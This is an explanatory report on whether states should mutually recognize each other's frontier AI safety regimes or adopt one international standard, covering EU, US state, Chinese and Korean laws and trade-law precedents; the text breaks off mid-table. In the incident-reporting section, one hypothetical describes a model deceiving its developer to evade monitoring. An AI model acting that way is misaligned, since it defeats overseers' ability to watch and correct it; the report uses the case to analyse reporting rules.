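# Mutual recognition of national AI safety regimes or a single international standard

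## What would states recognize, and how does that differ from sharing one standard?

Mutual recognition means that states accept each other's safety checks or rules as good enough for their own markets. Governments use it for goods such as telecoms equipment and medicines, and for parts of finance. The usual alternative is a single international standard, where every participating state adopts the same requirements. Governments face the same choice with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), because they regulate country by country while a company can train a model in one country and sell it in most others.

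Suppose two states, A and B, each require a frontier developer, a company that trains frontier models, to get a licence before it releases one. Each state is home to one developer, and both developers want customers in both markets. The two governments have tried to write a common rulebook and failed. Officials in A want limits on what a model can do, enforced by tests before release. Officials in B care more about human oversight of models already in use. This example is invented, but real jurisdictions do differ in similar ways. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that a system is safe, observes that jurisdictions stress different aspects of safety, including capability thresholds and human oversight. The think tank CSIS found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that countries and US states still disagree on key definitions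 and on scope.

If the talks end there, each developer needs two licences and takes two sets of tests. IOSCO (2015), the international body of securities regulators, calls this default "national treatment", meaning that a state puts foreign firms through the same procedures as its own, regardless of how well they are supervised at home.

### A shared rulebook, a reciprocal deal or a one-sided decision

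Under a harmonized standard, A and B would adopt one set of requirements, with the same tests, pass marks and duty to report accidents. They have failed to agree on such a standard. Even if they did agree, they would still have to decide whether to accept each other's checks. B could copy A's tests word for word and still insist on running them again itself, so a developer would have to go through the same tests twice.

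Under a mutual recognition agreement, two states keep their own rules, and each promises to accept something the other has done. Trade officials use the term narrowly. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016), a study for the OECD, reserves it for agreements on conformity assessment, meaning the testing, inspection or auditing that shows whether a product or firm meets a requirement. The study treats recognition of another country's rules as different and far more ambitious. Writers on finance use the term more broadly, so that recognition can also cover licences and rules, and this sense suits AI better.

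In an equivalence determination, B decides by itself that A's regime achieves the same results as its own, and lets A's developer into its market. A need not do the same, so B's developer may still lack access to A's market. The European Commission (2019), in *Equivalence in the area of financial services*, calls such decisions unilateral and discretionary. It can grant them for part of a sector, attach conditions or an expiry date, and suspend or withdraw them. A country that meets every criterion still has no right to a favourable answer, and the Commission also weighs matters well outside financial safety, such as sanctions policy and tax cooperation. Access on these terms gives A's developer an unreliable basis for investment, but much of the appeal for B is that it can restrict or withdraw that access.

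### Four things B could accept

In the most limited form of recognition, B accepts only A's test results. Suppose A's AI safety institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much a model helps a novice trying to grow a dangerous pathogen. B reads the report instead of repeating the test, so it can't watch the test or probe further when an answer looks odd. B still sets its own threshold and makes its own licensing decision, so a model could pass in A and fail in B with the same score.

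Safety testing of electrical goods already works roughly like this. Correia de Brito and colleagues describe a scheme with 57 members in which a testing body in one country issues a report and its counterparts in the others accept it. An AI report would need a lot of detail to be usable in the same way, because otherwise the country receiving it would have a number and little idea what it measures. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what frontier assessments should disclose, including which system the testers examined, what tools it could use, how they drew out its abilities and how they checked the results.

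Recognizing a certificate requires more trust, because the certificate includes a judgment that the developer complies. An assessor in A examines the developer against B's requirements and certifies that it meets them, and B admits the model without a second examination. The classic agreement for goods works this way. Correia de Brito and colleagues explain that the importing state changes none of its safety objectives or procedures. It accepts only that particular bodies abroad are competent and know its rules, and it usually confirms this before letting them start. B therefore no longer decides individual cases, but it still sets the rules and has a say over who may apply them.

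The developer avoids double testing, delay and the risk that B rejects a model over a small difference in procedure, but it still has to satisfy two rulebooks. One assessment under the exporter's own rules can serve both markets only where the rules already match. Switzerland has that kind of agreement with the EU, which is described in *International Agreements (Mutual Recognition Agreements)* from SECO, part of the Swiss economic ministry. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes some parts of such a system for AI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would certify private assessors, and common standards would make audits usable across jurisdictions. OpenAI would benefit directly from fewer audits, which is a reason to look closely at what the audits would cover, though not to dismiss the idea.

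When B recognizes a licence, it accepts a permission that A's regulator granted under A's rules. That is a large step, because B relies on A's judgement that the company is competent and the remaining risk is tolerable. B can still set the terms of entry. In an example from an IOSCO report, Australia exempts some foreign financial firms from its own licence if their home regulation is sufficiently equivalent, but only for service to wholesale clients. The firm must accept the jurisdiction of Australian courts, and its home regulator must have a working cooperation arrangement with Australia's. At the time of the report, 638 firms relied on the exemption. An AI version might let A's developer sell to large companies in B but not to the general public, though the comparison would be weaker for a model that a large company's employee could do damage with.

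If B recognizes A's whole regime, it admits whatever A lets its developer release. B stops applying its own rules to that developer, both before and after the product enters B's market. B also accepts A's future rules, so if A's legislature weakens the law next year, the weaker law governs part of B's market until B responds. B keeps its rules for its own developer, any exceptions it negotiated, and the right to pull out.

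Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two examples for goods of the form of recognition that requires the most trust, the EU's internal market and the Trans-Tasman arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Both also harmonize rules for selected products and give some functions to common bodies, and the EU has a court to settle disputes. So this form of recognition has developed alongside much of the shared rulemaking it might seem to replace.

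The levels also overlap. Australia recognizes a licence only after examining the regime under which it was issued. B would probably need to do the same, so even a modest-looking agreement could require its officials to study most of A's system.

### Comparing rules or comparing results

State B could judge whether state A's regime is good enough by comparing either the text of their laws or the outcomes. Suppose A requires tests for weapons-related knowledge before release, while B requires developers to monitor live use and block dangerous requests. An official who compares the laws line by line would fail A because its law has no monitoring clause. An official who compares outcomes would ask whether each regime keeps usable weapons advice away from the public. Both regimes might do so, or both might fail, and a line-by-line comparison would not reveal that shared failure.

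According to IOSCO, many securities regulators prefer to compare outcomes. The regulator first chooses the results it wants, which its own regime must be able to achieve. It then decides which aspects of the foreign system would show whether that system achieves them too, and gathers and evaluates the relevant material. This includes the text of the law, the foreign regulator's powers and resources, its inspections and its record of helping authorities abroad. The European Commission's *What the EU is doing and why* summarizes the Commission's own assessment as checking whether the foreign rules are legally binding, are effectively supervised and achieve the same results as the EU's.

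A treaty between Britain and Switzerland, in force since January 2026, takes the same approach. HM Treasury's *The Berne Financial Services Agreement* (2023) presents it as doing away with line-by-line assessment. Each state judges whether the other's system achieves comparable goals, such as financial stability and investor protection. Where it defers to that system, the other state's firms can follow their home rules.

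The main advantage of comparing outcomes is that it can expose a good law that nobody enforces, but it also gives the assessor more discretion. An outcome such as "market integrity" can be interpreted in many ways, and IOSCO notes that regulators define their outcomes with varying degrees of specificity. An outcome defined in enough detail is effectively a rule, so if B promises to judge A's regime only by its results, A learns little until B specifies which results.

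Comparing outcomes is harder for frontier AI than for finance. Financial regulators can look at bank failures and investors' losses, but the worst outcomes that AI regulators fear have not happened. B would have to infer safety from tests, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* warns that unstandardized evaluation methods make the evidence hard to verify or reproduce. B's officials might end up comparing reports of tests that measure different things.

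### Who watches the developer

For a developer in state A, A is the home state, which supervises the developer, and B is the host state, which admits the developer's models because it relies on A's supervision. The roles swap for a developer in B. Recognition shifts work from the host state to the home state. Only a little of the work shifts when B accepts a test result from A, but nearly all of it does when B accepts A's regime.

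B depends on A even before it signs any agreement. IOSCO reports that regulators who license foreign firms directly still run into foreign laws that restrict their access to records or require the local regulator to conduct or coordinate inspections. An AI regulator in B could face the same problem, because the developer's staff, training records and unreleased models may all be in A. B can refuse a licence, but it can't easily carry out its own inspection.

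A recognition agreement might therefore give B more information about the developer, if it obliges A to share what it knows. The British-Swiss treaty, the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement ... on Mutual Recognition in Financial Services* (2026), requires supervisors to give each other the documents they need for their work under the treaty and to try to volunteer other useful information. Recognition continues by default when one side changes its rules. Either side can take urgent protective measures without asking first, and a state that has deferred to the other can withdraw recognition after it gives notice, explains its reasons and holds consultations.

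In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) recommend a similar balance for AI. They argue that Britain should rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it can, and keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. They add that no state can create a system of mutual assurances alone.

### The hopes and the fears

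Recognition might not end the deadlock between A and B. Its attraction is that they would no longer need to agree on a rulebook, but they would still need to agree that each other's rulebook is adequate, which may be the same dispute. Verdier (2011), writing on securities regulation, concluded that bilateral recognition is most likely to succeed between developed markets with similar regulatory objectives and resources. Those states would presumably also find a common standard easiest to write, so if he is right, recognition helps least between the states that are most deadlocked.

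Another hope is to reduce duplicated testing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that AI companies will not want to wait through many rounds of evaluations that provide the same evidence, which is surely true. How much they would save depends on how often A and B want the same evidence, and a second test is useful if it catches something the first one missed.

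The main fear is that if B must admit any model that A has licensed, developers may settle in whichever state has the weakest requirements, and states may compete to weaken their own. Whether this would happen depends on how much it costs developers to move, what a lenient state gains by attracting them, and how quickly B can stop accepting A's licenses.

The other fear is that B may accept a test that A ran badly, or a licence that A granted under pressure from its own industry, and learn of the problem only after an accident. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that AI harms can cross borders, so people in B could suffer from a failure in A whether or not B had recognized A's tests or licences. Recognition might make that exposure worse, or it might give B some influence over a risk it already bears.

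AI offers little direct evidence here, because rival AI powers share no general licensing system. The advocacy group ARI (2026) reported in August that the US administration was regularly preventing frontier releases on unspecified criteria. A foreign regulator could hardly recognize that as equivalent to its own regime, because there would be no stated requirements to compare. OpenAI's blueprint would require government evaluation of the most capable models but would not give evaluators the power to approve or block a release. The campaign group ControlAI, by contrast, proposes licences, including one for training any model with more than 10^25 computing operations.

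Much of the evidence on recognition comes from trade in goods and from finance, where regulators have relied on one another for decades. Even attempts to measure recognition in AI have to use indicators that aren't specific to AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, scores countries partly on whether their accreditation body belongs to one of two international arrangements, the IAF's or ILAC's, that cover certifiers and laboratories of every kind.

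## How far apart are today's AI safety regimes, and do any recognize each other?

The EU and some US states have passed frontier AI laws that foreign officials can now assess. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Under all of these laws, a developer can release a model without a licence as long as it has a safety plan, assesses the model's risks and reports serious incidents.

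The AI Act describes its duties broadly. For the most capable models, CSIS lists model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers sign to show how they will comply. The US states put more of the detail in the law. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is reported in *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers (November 2026), and the Illinois audit rule is described in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). Most of the other terms come from CSIS's comparison and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

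| Regime | Covers | Safety framework | Testing before release | Outside audit | Incident deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Models from 10^25 operations, plus smaller ones the EU designates | Yes, under the Code | Developer must evaluate the model, alone or with outsiders | Code requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
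| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Yes, published | Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments by the release date | Optional, but large developers must disclose outsiders' role | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Yes, published | Risk assessment | Optional, with disclosure | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
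| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yes, published | Risk assessment | Annual, from 2028 | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Can fall on outside evaluators as well as developers |

### Similar duties, different reach

CSIS compared nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026. Six were US state bills, including one that California's governor had vetoed and two that had not passed. The others were the safety chapter of the EU Code, the commitments that leading AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from the developer Anthropic. All nine ask a developer to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess its models' risks and take steps to reduce them. CSIS sees this as an emerging global baseline.

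"Global" overstates the range of the sample, which includes no Asian law and six bills from US states. State legislators copy from one another, so agreement among those six bills is weaker evidence than agreement among six countries would be. CSIS also says the European and American texts resemble each other because much the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on both. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for example, was vice chair of one of the EU Code's working groups and co-wrote the expert report behind SB 53. This overlap probably makes the laws easier to compare.

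The state bills tended to lose their toughest provisions before becoming law. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have stopped developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk, but the state's legislators removed that provision. CSIS concludes that the measures with the widest support are the least that everyone involved could accept.

The laws also cover different models. CSIS, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. All of them would come under the EU's strictest duties, but only the top three would come under California's. The count is now out of date, but the difference still matters because SB 53 requires no safety framework or incident report for models between 10^25 and 10^26, so the EU would have nothing to recognize.

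The regimes also cover different risks. Every US bill that CSIS examined covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. The newer bills add loss of control over the model. The EU Code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A European official might therefore accept a Californian assessment of weapons risks but still need a separate one for manipulation. The EU already grants this kind of partial recognition in finance.

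### Safety frameworks and incident reports

Published frameworks are probably the easiest place to start. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must then follow the framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. CSIS cites Oxford research that found a good deal of overlap between companies' existing frameworks and the EU Code.

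A developer could therefore use one document for much of both regimes. This limits the benefit of recognition, since not having to send the same document to a second regulator saves little work.

The two laws differ more in what the document has to achieve. SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, so a company could publish a lenient plan, follow it faithfully and comply with that part of the law. The AI Act makes risk mitigation itself a duty. If EU officials compared outcomes, their answer might depend more on which company's plan they read than on California's statute. The plan they read might also be incomplete, because developers can redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 gives foreign officials no right to see it.

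The regimes' deadlines for reporting incidents are easier to reconcile than their definitions of an incident, because a developer can meet every deadline by meeting the shortest one.

Suppose a chatbot's advice contributes to one person's death. The EU Code gives developers ten days to report a death, according to CSIS's summary, but California's SB 53 probably wouldn't require a report in this case. SB 53 requires developers to report a death only in narrower circumstances, such as when someone has stolen or tampered with the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the developer has lost control of the model, or a catastrophic risk has come about. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

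Suppose a model in ordinary use deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Nobody is hurt, but the episode shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. California requires the developer to report this. The EU might not, because the EU categories that CSIS lists all involve a disruption, a security breach or actual harm. If either side relied on the other's system instead of its own, it would lose reports it now wants.

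A foreign regulator might not receive California's incident reports. They go to the Office of Emergency Services, and that office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. Foreign regulators aren't on the list. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary, but it will be anonymized and will come too late for a regulator that needs to act within days. An equivalence finding on incident reports would need a separate arrangement for sharing them.

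Penalties would be another obstacle, since a regulator that compares outcomes has to ask whether firms have reason to obey. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large and 0.01% for one with revenue of $10 billion. The EU could fine the bigger company up to $300 million. The real difference in deterrence is probably smaller, because California can fine a developer for each violation and bad publicity may hurt more than the fine, but it would still be hard to call the two regimes equally strict.

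### Audits, prior approval and content

Even US states differ on whether to require third-party evaluation. CSIS recounts that California's legislators added this requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act, while Illinois kept one. The EU Code requires third-party evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer can't find suitable experts.

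An Illinois audit and a European model evaluation also serve different purposes, so neither would fully replace the other. The Illinois evaluator has to identify where the developer has failed to comply with the law, while an outside tester under the EU Code examines what the model can do.

California has since moved closer to Illinois. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes two new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that create a state-recognized system for auditing AI. WilmerHale counts California as the third state to adopt one, after Connecticut and Virginia, though Governor Gavin Newsom calls the framework the first in the nation in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He says it certifies independent verification organizations to review models for safety risks and holds auditors to standards of independence and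 integrity. This determines who is fit to audit but does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor. It could still help with recognition, because another government would find it easier to trust assessors whom a public authority had already vetted.

The same executive order shows how quickly a comparison of regimes can go out of date. In June, CSIS reported that legislators had lost interest in a "kill switch", a requirement to be able to shut a model down completely. In September, Newsom moved to speed up AI oversight, seek independent safety audits and advance a proposed emergency kill switch (Cirrone, 2026, *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order*).

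China is the main example of control before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an official filing before a company offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion. The rules also cover political content. A European regulator might learn from a Chinese test for weapons knowledge, but it couldn't treat a review of political content as evidence of safety in the European sense. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept an American assessment that didn't cover political content.

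Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the European and American laws. Developers of systems above a computing threshold must assess and reduce risks and prepare for incidents, but they don't need prior approval. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is tiny for a frontier developer. Korea also requires larger foreign companies with no office in the country to appoint a local representative, which suggests that it expects to supervise foreign developers itself.

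The US federal government has no comparable statute. At the end of September 2026, executives of leading AI companies met President Trump in Washington and endorsed what WilmerHale describes as a vision that favours self-regulation over government oversight. Six companies signed the resulting White House accord. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, after the auditors are supposed to be in place. Because the accord is voluntary, the EU would find very little to recognize if it applied its test for foreign financial rules.

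Federal officials have more influence than the lack of a statute suggests. CSIS reports that five companies have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, evaluate their models before release. CSIS also reports that on June 12, 2026, the government used export controls to block people who weren't US citizens from using two Anthropic models. A foreign regulator assessing the American regime would need to understand decisions like that as well as the written rules, and would struggle to predict the next one.

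### Foreign assessors under the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act has a narrow recognition clause. Article 39 allows an assessment body from outside the EU to do the work of a "notified body", an organization that an EU member state designates to check whether certain products comply with the law. The EU must have concluded an agreement with the foreign body's country, and the body must either meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance".

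That last phrase applies to the assessor and doesn't make another country's AI law equivalent to the EU's. If the EU had such an agreement with Japan, an authorized laboratory in Tokyo would check a product against the AI Act. A finding that the product met Japanese rules would have no effect in Europe. This is mutual recognition in the narrow sense that trade officials use.

The European Commission's *Recital 127* explains the clause. A recital gives the reasons for an EU law and helps courts interpret it, but does not itself create obligations. This one refers to the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade and supports mutual recognition of assessment results wherever the assessor is based, on the same two conditions: the assessor must meet the Act's requirements, and the EU must have an agreement with the assessor's country. It also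 urges the Commission to pursue such agreements, so the EU has at least said it wants to use the clause.

Even if the Commission succeeds, frontier developers may see little benefit. The Act's provisions on notified bodies are in its chapter on high-risk systems, such as AI used in medical devices or hiring. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and a developer doesn't need a notified body's certificate to release a frontier model. Article 39 could help an American company that sells a high-risk product in Europe, although the European standards that assessors would use are behind schedule. But Article 39 wouldn't let a test by the US government, or an audit under Illinois law, satisfy the EU's rules on frontier models.

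The US Constitution also makes recognition harder to negotiate. Article 39 requires an agreement with a country, but US states cannot make treaties and need Congress's consent for other agreements with foreign powers. The states with binding frontier AI laws are therefore poorly placed to negotiate recognition, and the federal government, which could negotiate it, has no comparable law. The EU could still decide by itself to treat California's rules as equivalent, but it would first have to pass a law allowing such decisions for frontier models.

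### Federal rules in place of California's

California's SB 53 contains something closer to an equivalence determination, though it applies only within the United States and only to incident reporting. The law lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's reporting rules. The federal document must set reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

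A developer that wants to use the federal substitute must tell the office. It then counts as complying with the state's reporting rules as long as it meets the federal ones. If it falls short of the federal standard, it violates California law. The office must cancel the designation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions. This requirement is stricter than the EU's practice in finance, where the Commission has wide discretion over when to withdraw recognition.

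As a result, a federal guidance document that might not be binding under federal law could become enforceable in California once a developer chose to rely on it. California would not depend on federal officials to enforce the rule, because its own attorney general could sue a large developer that broke it. This removes much of the danger of relying on a weak foreign regulator, and it might be a useful model for countries that trust each other's laws more than each other's enforcement.

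But California would give up some information. The federal document doesn't have to require reports to the state, so federal officials could learn of an incident before California officials do. An attorney general who never sees a report would also find it difficult to prove that a developer filed it late. A similar clause between countries would need to guarantee access to the reports.

The clause leaves the rest of SB 53 in place, so a developer that follows a designated federal rule must still publish its framework and its summaries of risk assessments. The clause also doesn't cover foreign law, so the office couldn't designate the EU Code even if it thought the Code was stricter. Foreign rules have only an indirect influence, because developers must explain how they incorporate international standards, and the state's Department of Technology must consider thresholds in such standards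 when it recommends changes to SB 53's definitions.

Substitution also requires a federal document good enough to designate. In his September 2026 order, Newsom complained that Congress had not acted. CSIS describes a bipartisan draft bill from June that would adopt many of the states' ideas and block state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passed something like that, substitution might become largely irrelevant, because federal law would override the states' laws.

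### OpenAI's request to California

OpenAI had asked for much more. Its chief global affairs officer made the request in a letter to Newsom dated August 11, 2025, seven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53 (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Lehane proposed that California treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code or entered into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI made the same proposal publicly in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*.

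As worded, this request would treat a developer as compliant in California once it signed the EU Code, whether or not it then complied with the Code. Under SB 53's clause on federal rules, by contrast, the developer has to meet the substitute standard and breaks state law if it doesn't.

Companies don't always keep the commitments they sign. CSIS cites a tracker that graded developers on how well they had kept their Seoul commitments. Anthropic got a B–, and the other leading developers got a C or worse. The grades involve judgment, and the EU Code, unlike the Seoul commitments, is backed by a binding law. Even so, a state that accepted a signature as proof of compliance would be relying on someone else to check, and under a voluntary federal agreement it might be unclear who would do so.

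Lehane had a good argument about testing. A national agency can use classified information and national security expertise that a state doesn't have, so it makes little sense for California to build its own laboratory for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons. The state could reasonably accept federal results on that question. But the argument doesn't apply to the rest of the law, because Californians can't learn from a federal weapons test what is in a company's safety plan, whether the company follows it, or whether an incident happened after the model's release.

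OpenAI also warned in the letter that inconsistent rules would burden American companies while Chinese competitors ignored them. OpenAI stood to benefit from its own proposal. It had just announced that it would sign the EU Code and had already committed to federal testing, so the proposal would have excused it from California's requirements with little extra work. The exemption in the final law was much narrower, covering only incident reporting and accepting only federal rules as a substitute.

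### How common is recognition elsewhere?

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), which the World Internet Conference published in November, is the broadest attempt at a count. It covers 24 countries, including the US, China, Korea, Britain and three EU members, and uses public information up to the end of August. On one of its 22 indicators, "Mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution, and cross-border enforcement capacity", fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements.

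It would be a mistake to read this as seven countries that recognize foreign AI rules. The indicator combines six yes-or-no facts:

- The national accreditation body belongs to an international recognition arrangement for certifiers or laboratories.
- The country has signed a regulatory cooperation arrangement that involves AI.
- Some official channel accepts cross-border complaints or disputes about AI.
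- The country has taken part in a joint investigation, or similar cooperation, on AI since 2024.
- A court or authority has ruled on a foreign AI provider since 2024.
- Market-access or compliance checks apply to AI services from abroad.

A country counts as relatively stable if it reaches either of the top two of five tiers. The top tier requires all six facts. The second requires the joint investigation or cooperation, the ruling on a foreign provider, and either the complaints channel or the market-access checks, but it doesn't require membership in a recognition arrangement.

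This produces some strange results. A country whose accreditation body has joined the international arrangement and whose government has signed an AI cooperation agreement falls into the lowest tier if it has done nothing else on the list. Another country could reach the second tier by requiring compliance checks on foreign AI services, investigating a foreign chatbot with a neighbouring country's help and fining the company that made it. Those measures may be good regulation, but they are almost the opposite of accepting the foreign company's home supervision.

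The six facts don't include whether a country accepts another's AI test results, certificates or rules. The figure therefore reflects cross-border enforcement more than recognition, and the number of countries that recognize each other's frontier AI regimes could well be lower than seven.

Qiao and colleagues chose countries partly because public information was available, do not extend their findings beyond the sample, and warn that they may have missed some arrangements. They count EU regulations for France, Germany and Italy, so three of the 24 countries share much of their law.

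Only around a quarter of the countries in the study had relatively stable systems for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. About a fifth had them for deployment controls such as approval, licensing and filing, and about two-thirds had them for setting and updating standards. Incident reporting may be one of the better candidates for recognition between Europe and California, but most of the countries studied don't yet have a developed reporting system for others to recognize. The study recommends that governments begin by comparing methods and testing models together, and only then gradually explore mutual recognition of the results.

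## How does recognition work in trade law, and what has it delivered?

Trade law encourages recognition but rarely requires it. The main treaty for goods is the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which binds every WTO member, including the United States, China and the EU. It would cover a robot or a medical scanner that runs on a frontier model.

The agreement's strongest duty, in Article 2.4, is to use common standards. A government that regulates a product must use the relevant international standard as a basis for its rules if one exists or is nearly finished. It can depart from the standard if following it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate goal, such as safety or national security. Article 2.5 encourages governments to follow the standard by presuming that a safety rule in line with it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, so a state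 that complains has to prove otherwise.

Article 2.7, which covers foreign rules, requires much less. A government must give "positive consideration" to accepting another member's rules as equivalent, provided it is satisfied that they adequately meet its own objectives. A government that seriously considers a request and then refuses it has probably met this obligation.

The duty is somewhat stronger for tests and certificates. Article 6.1 requires members to accept the results of foreign conformity assessment "whenever possible", if they are satisfied that the foreign procedures give as much assurance as their own. The importing government can first ask for talks about whether the foreign assessors are competent, and it can limit acceptance to assessors that the exporting government has designated. Article 6.3 encourages members to be willing to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when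 another member asks, but it doesn't require them to conclude one.

For food, by contrast, Article 4 of the WTO's food-safety agreement (the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures) requires an importing state to accept foreign measures as equivalent if the exporting state objectively demonstrates that they achieve the importer's chosen level of protection. The burden of proof is heavy, and the exporting state must let the importer's officials inspect and test.

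A similar duty for AI would need a measurable level of protection, like the bacteria limit that a meat exporter can show its product meets.

### When the model is a service

Most people use frontier models over the internet, on servers that may be in another country. No product crosses the border, so this use may count as trade in services, which falls under the *General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS)* (1994). The OECD has described GATS as covering any service in any sector, including possible future ones. The classification is less obvious when a customer downloads a model and runs it locally.

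Article VII of GATS allows, but does not require, a state to recognize licences, certificates or "requirements met" in another country, either by agreement or by its own decision. A state that grants recognition to one country takes on duties that protect the countries it left out.

Suppose A and B agree to accept each other's licences for frontier developers, and a third state, C, also licenses developers. A and B must give C an adequate opportunity to negotiate to join their agreement or to negotiate a comparable one. If B had recognized A's regime through an equivalence determination, B would have to let C show that its regime deserved the same treatment. In both cases, B must not use recognition to discriminate between countries or as a disguised barrier to trade. Members must also tell the WTO when they open negotiations, early enough for others to express interest.

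C has a right to a hearing, but not to recognition. Still, B would need criteria that it could apply to both A and C. A US-EU agreement based only on political trust would be awkward to defend if China asked for the same terms. GATS has exceptions for public order, health and security, and governments would surely invoke them for frontier AI. But the health and public-order exceptions still forbid arbitrary discrimination between countries with similar conditions.

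Article VII concerns the authorization, licensing and certification of service *suppliers*, which fits a developer's licence well but may not fit a test report on one model. GATS's general rule against favouring one foreign country over another would probably still apply to the report.

### Cassis de Dijon and the laws behind it

The EU went much further among its own members. Germany had blocked imports of Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20% alcohol, because German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25%. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1979 that a product lawfully made and sold in one member state should generally be allowed into the others.

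The court still allowed a state to keep a product out when necessary to protect a public interest such as health or consumer protection. Germany argued that weak liqueurs would get people used to drinking, but this did not persuade the court, and a label stating the alcohol content would have protected buyers well enough. As Correia de Brito and colleagues explain the doctrine, a state cannot block a product over differences in technical detail if the exporting state protects people to an equivalent level.

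The ruling governs a minority of trade within the EU. As a rule of thumb, Correia de Brito and colleagues say that a little over 20% of goods trade within the EU depends on mutual recognition, and another 15 to 20% involves goods with no product regulation. The remaining 60% or so falls under common EU rules, which cover potentially deadly products such as cars, medicines and chemicals.

Recognition also made common rules easier to write. Until the early 1980s, EU governments had to agree unanimously on every technical detail, and they passed separate laws for things as small as car mirrors. They then moved to majority voting and, for many products, wrote only the safety objectives into law, leaving the detail to European standards bodies. A product that follows those standards is presumed to comply, but a manufacturer can use another design if it can show that the design is safe.

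Mutual recognition in the EU needs constant policing. Member states must notify the European Commission of draft national laws on products, and they submitted more than 12,000 over two decades. A 2008 regulation put the burden of proof on any state that wanted to block a product. The state had to show the risk, hear from the company and decide within 20 days, while the product stayed on sale. That procedure is sensible for a product like liqueur, but a state would want to be able to block a frontier AI model before arguing the case.

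Another weakness was that some governments approved domestic testing bodies that lacked the necessary skills, at times as a favour. In 2008 the EU introduced clearer quality criteria and required each country to have a single accreditation body, reviewed by its peers from other countries. The number of approved testing bodies then fell considerably. States that plan to rely on each other's AI auditors should expect that governments will again be tempted to approve unqualified domestic ones.

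Under their mutual recognition arrangement, Australia and New Zealand assume that their safety objectives are equivalent, with listed exceptions including medicines, hazardous chemicals, road vehicles and gas appliances. These four began as special exemptions and became permanent ones in 2010. Even two countries with a shared legal tradition and high mutual trust kept their own controls on dangerous products.

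### Six annexes between Europe and the United States

The 1998 agreement between the EU and the US is a better guide to what rival regulators can achieve. It covered only conformity assessments, which check whether products meet the rules, and left each side's rules unchanged. It had an annex for each of six sectors. Negotiators took four years to conclude it, even though business leaders lobbied hard for it. Some estimates put the savings above $1.5 billion.

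| Annex | Planned preparation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | 24 months | Began in December 2000 and was still working in 2016 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (interference between devices) | 24 months | Began in December 2000 and was still working in 2016 |
| Recreational boats | 18 months | Ran from June 2000 to 2006 |
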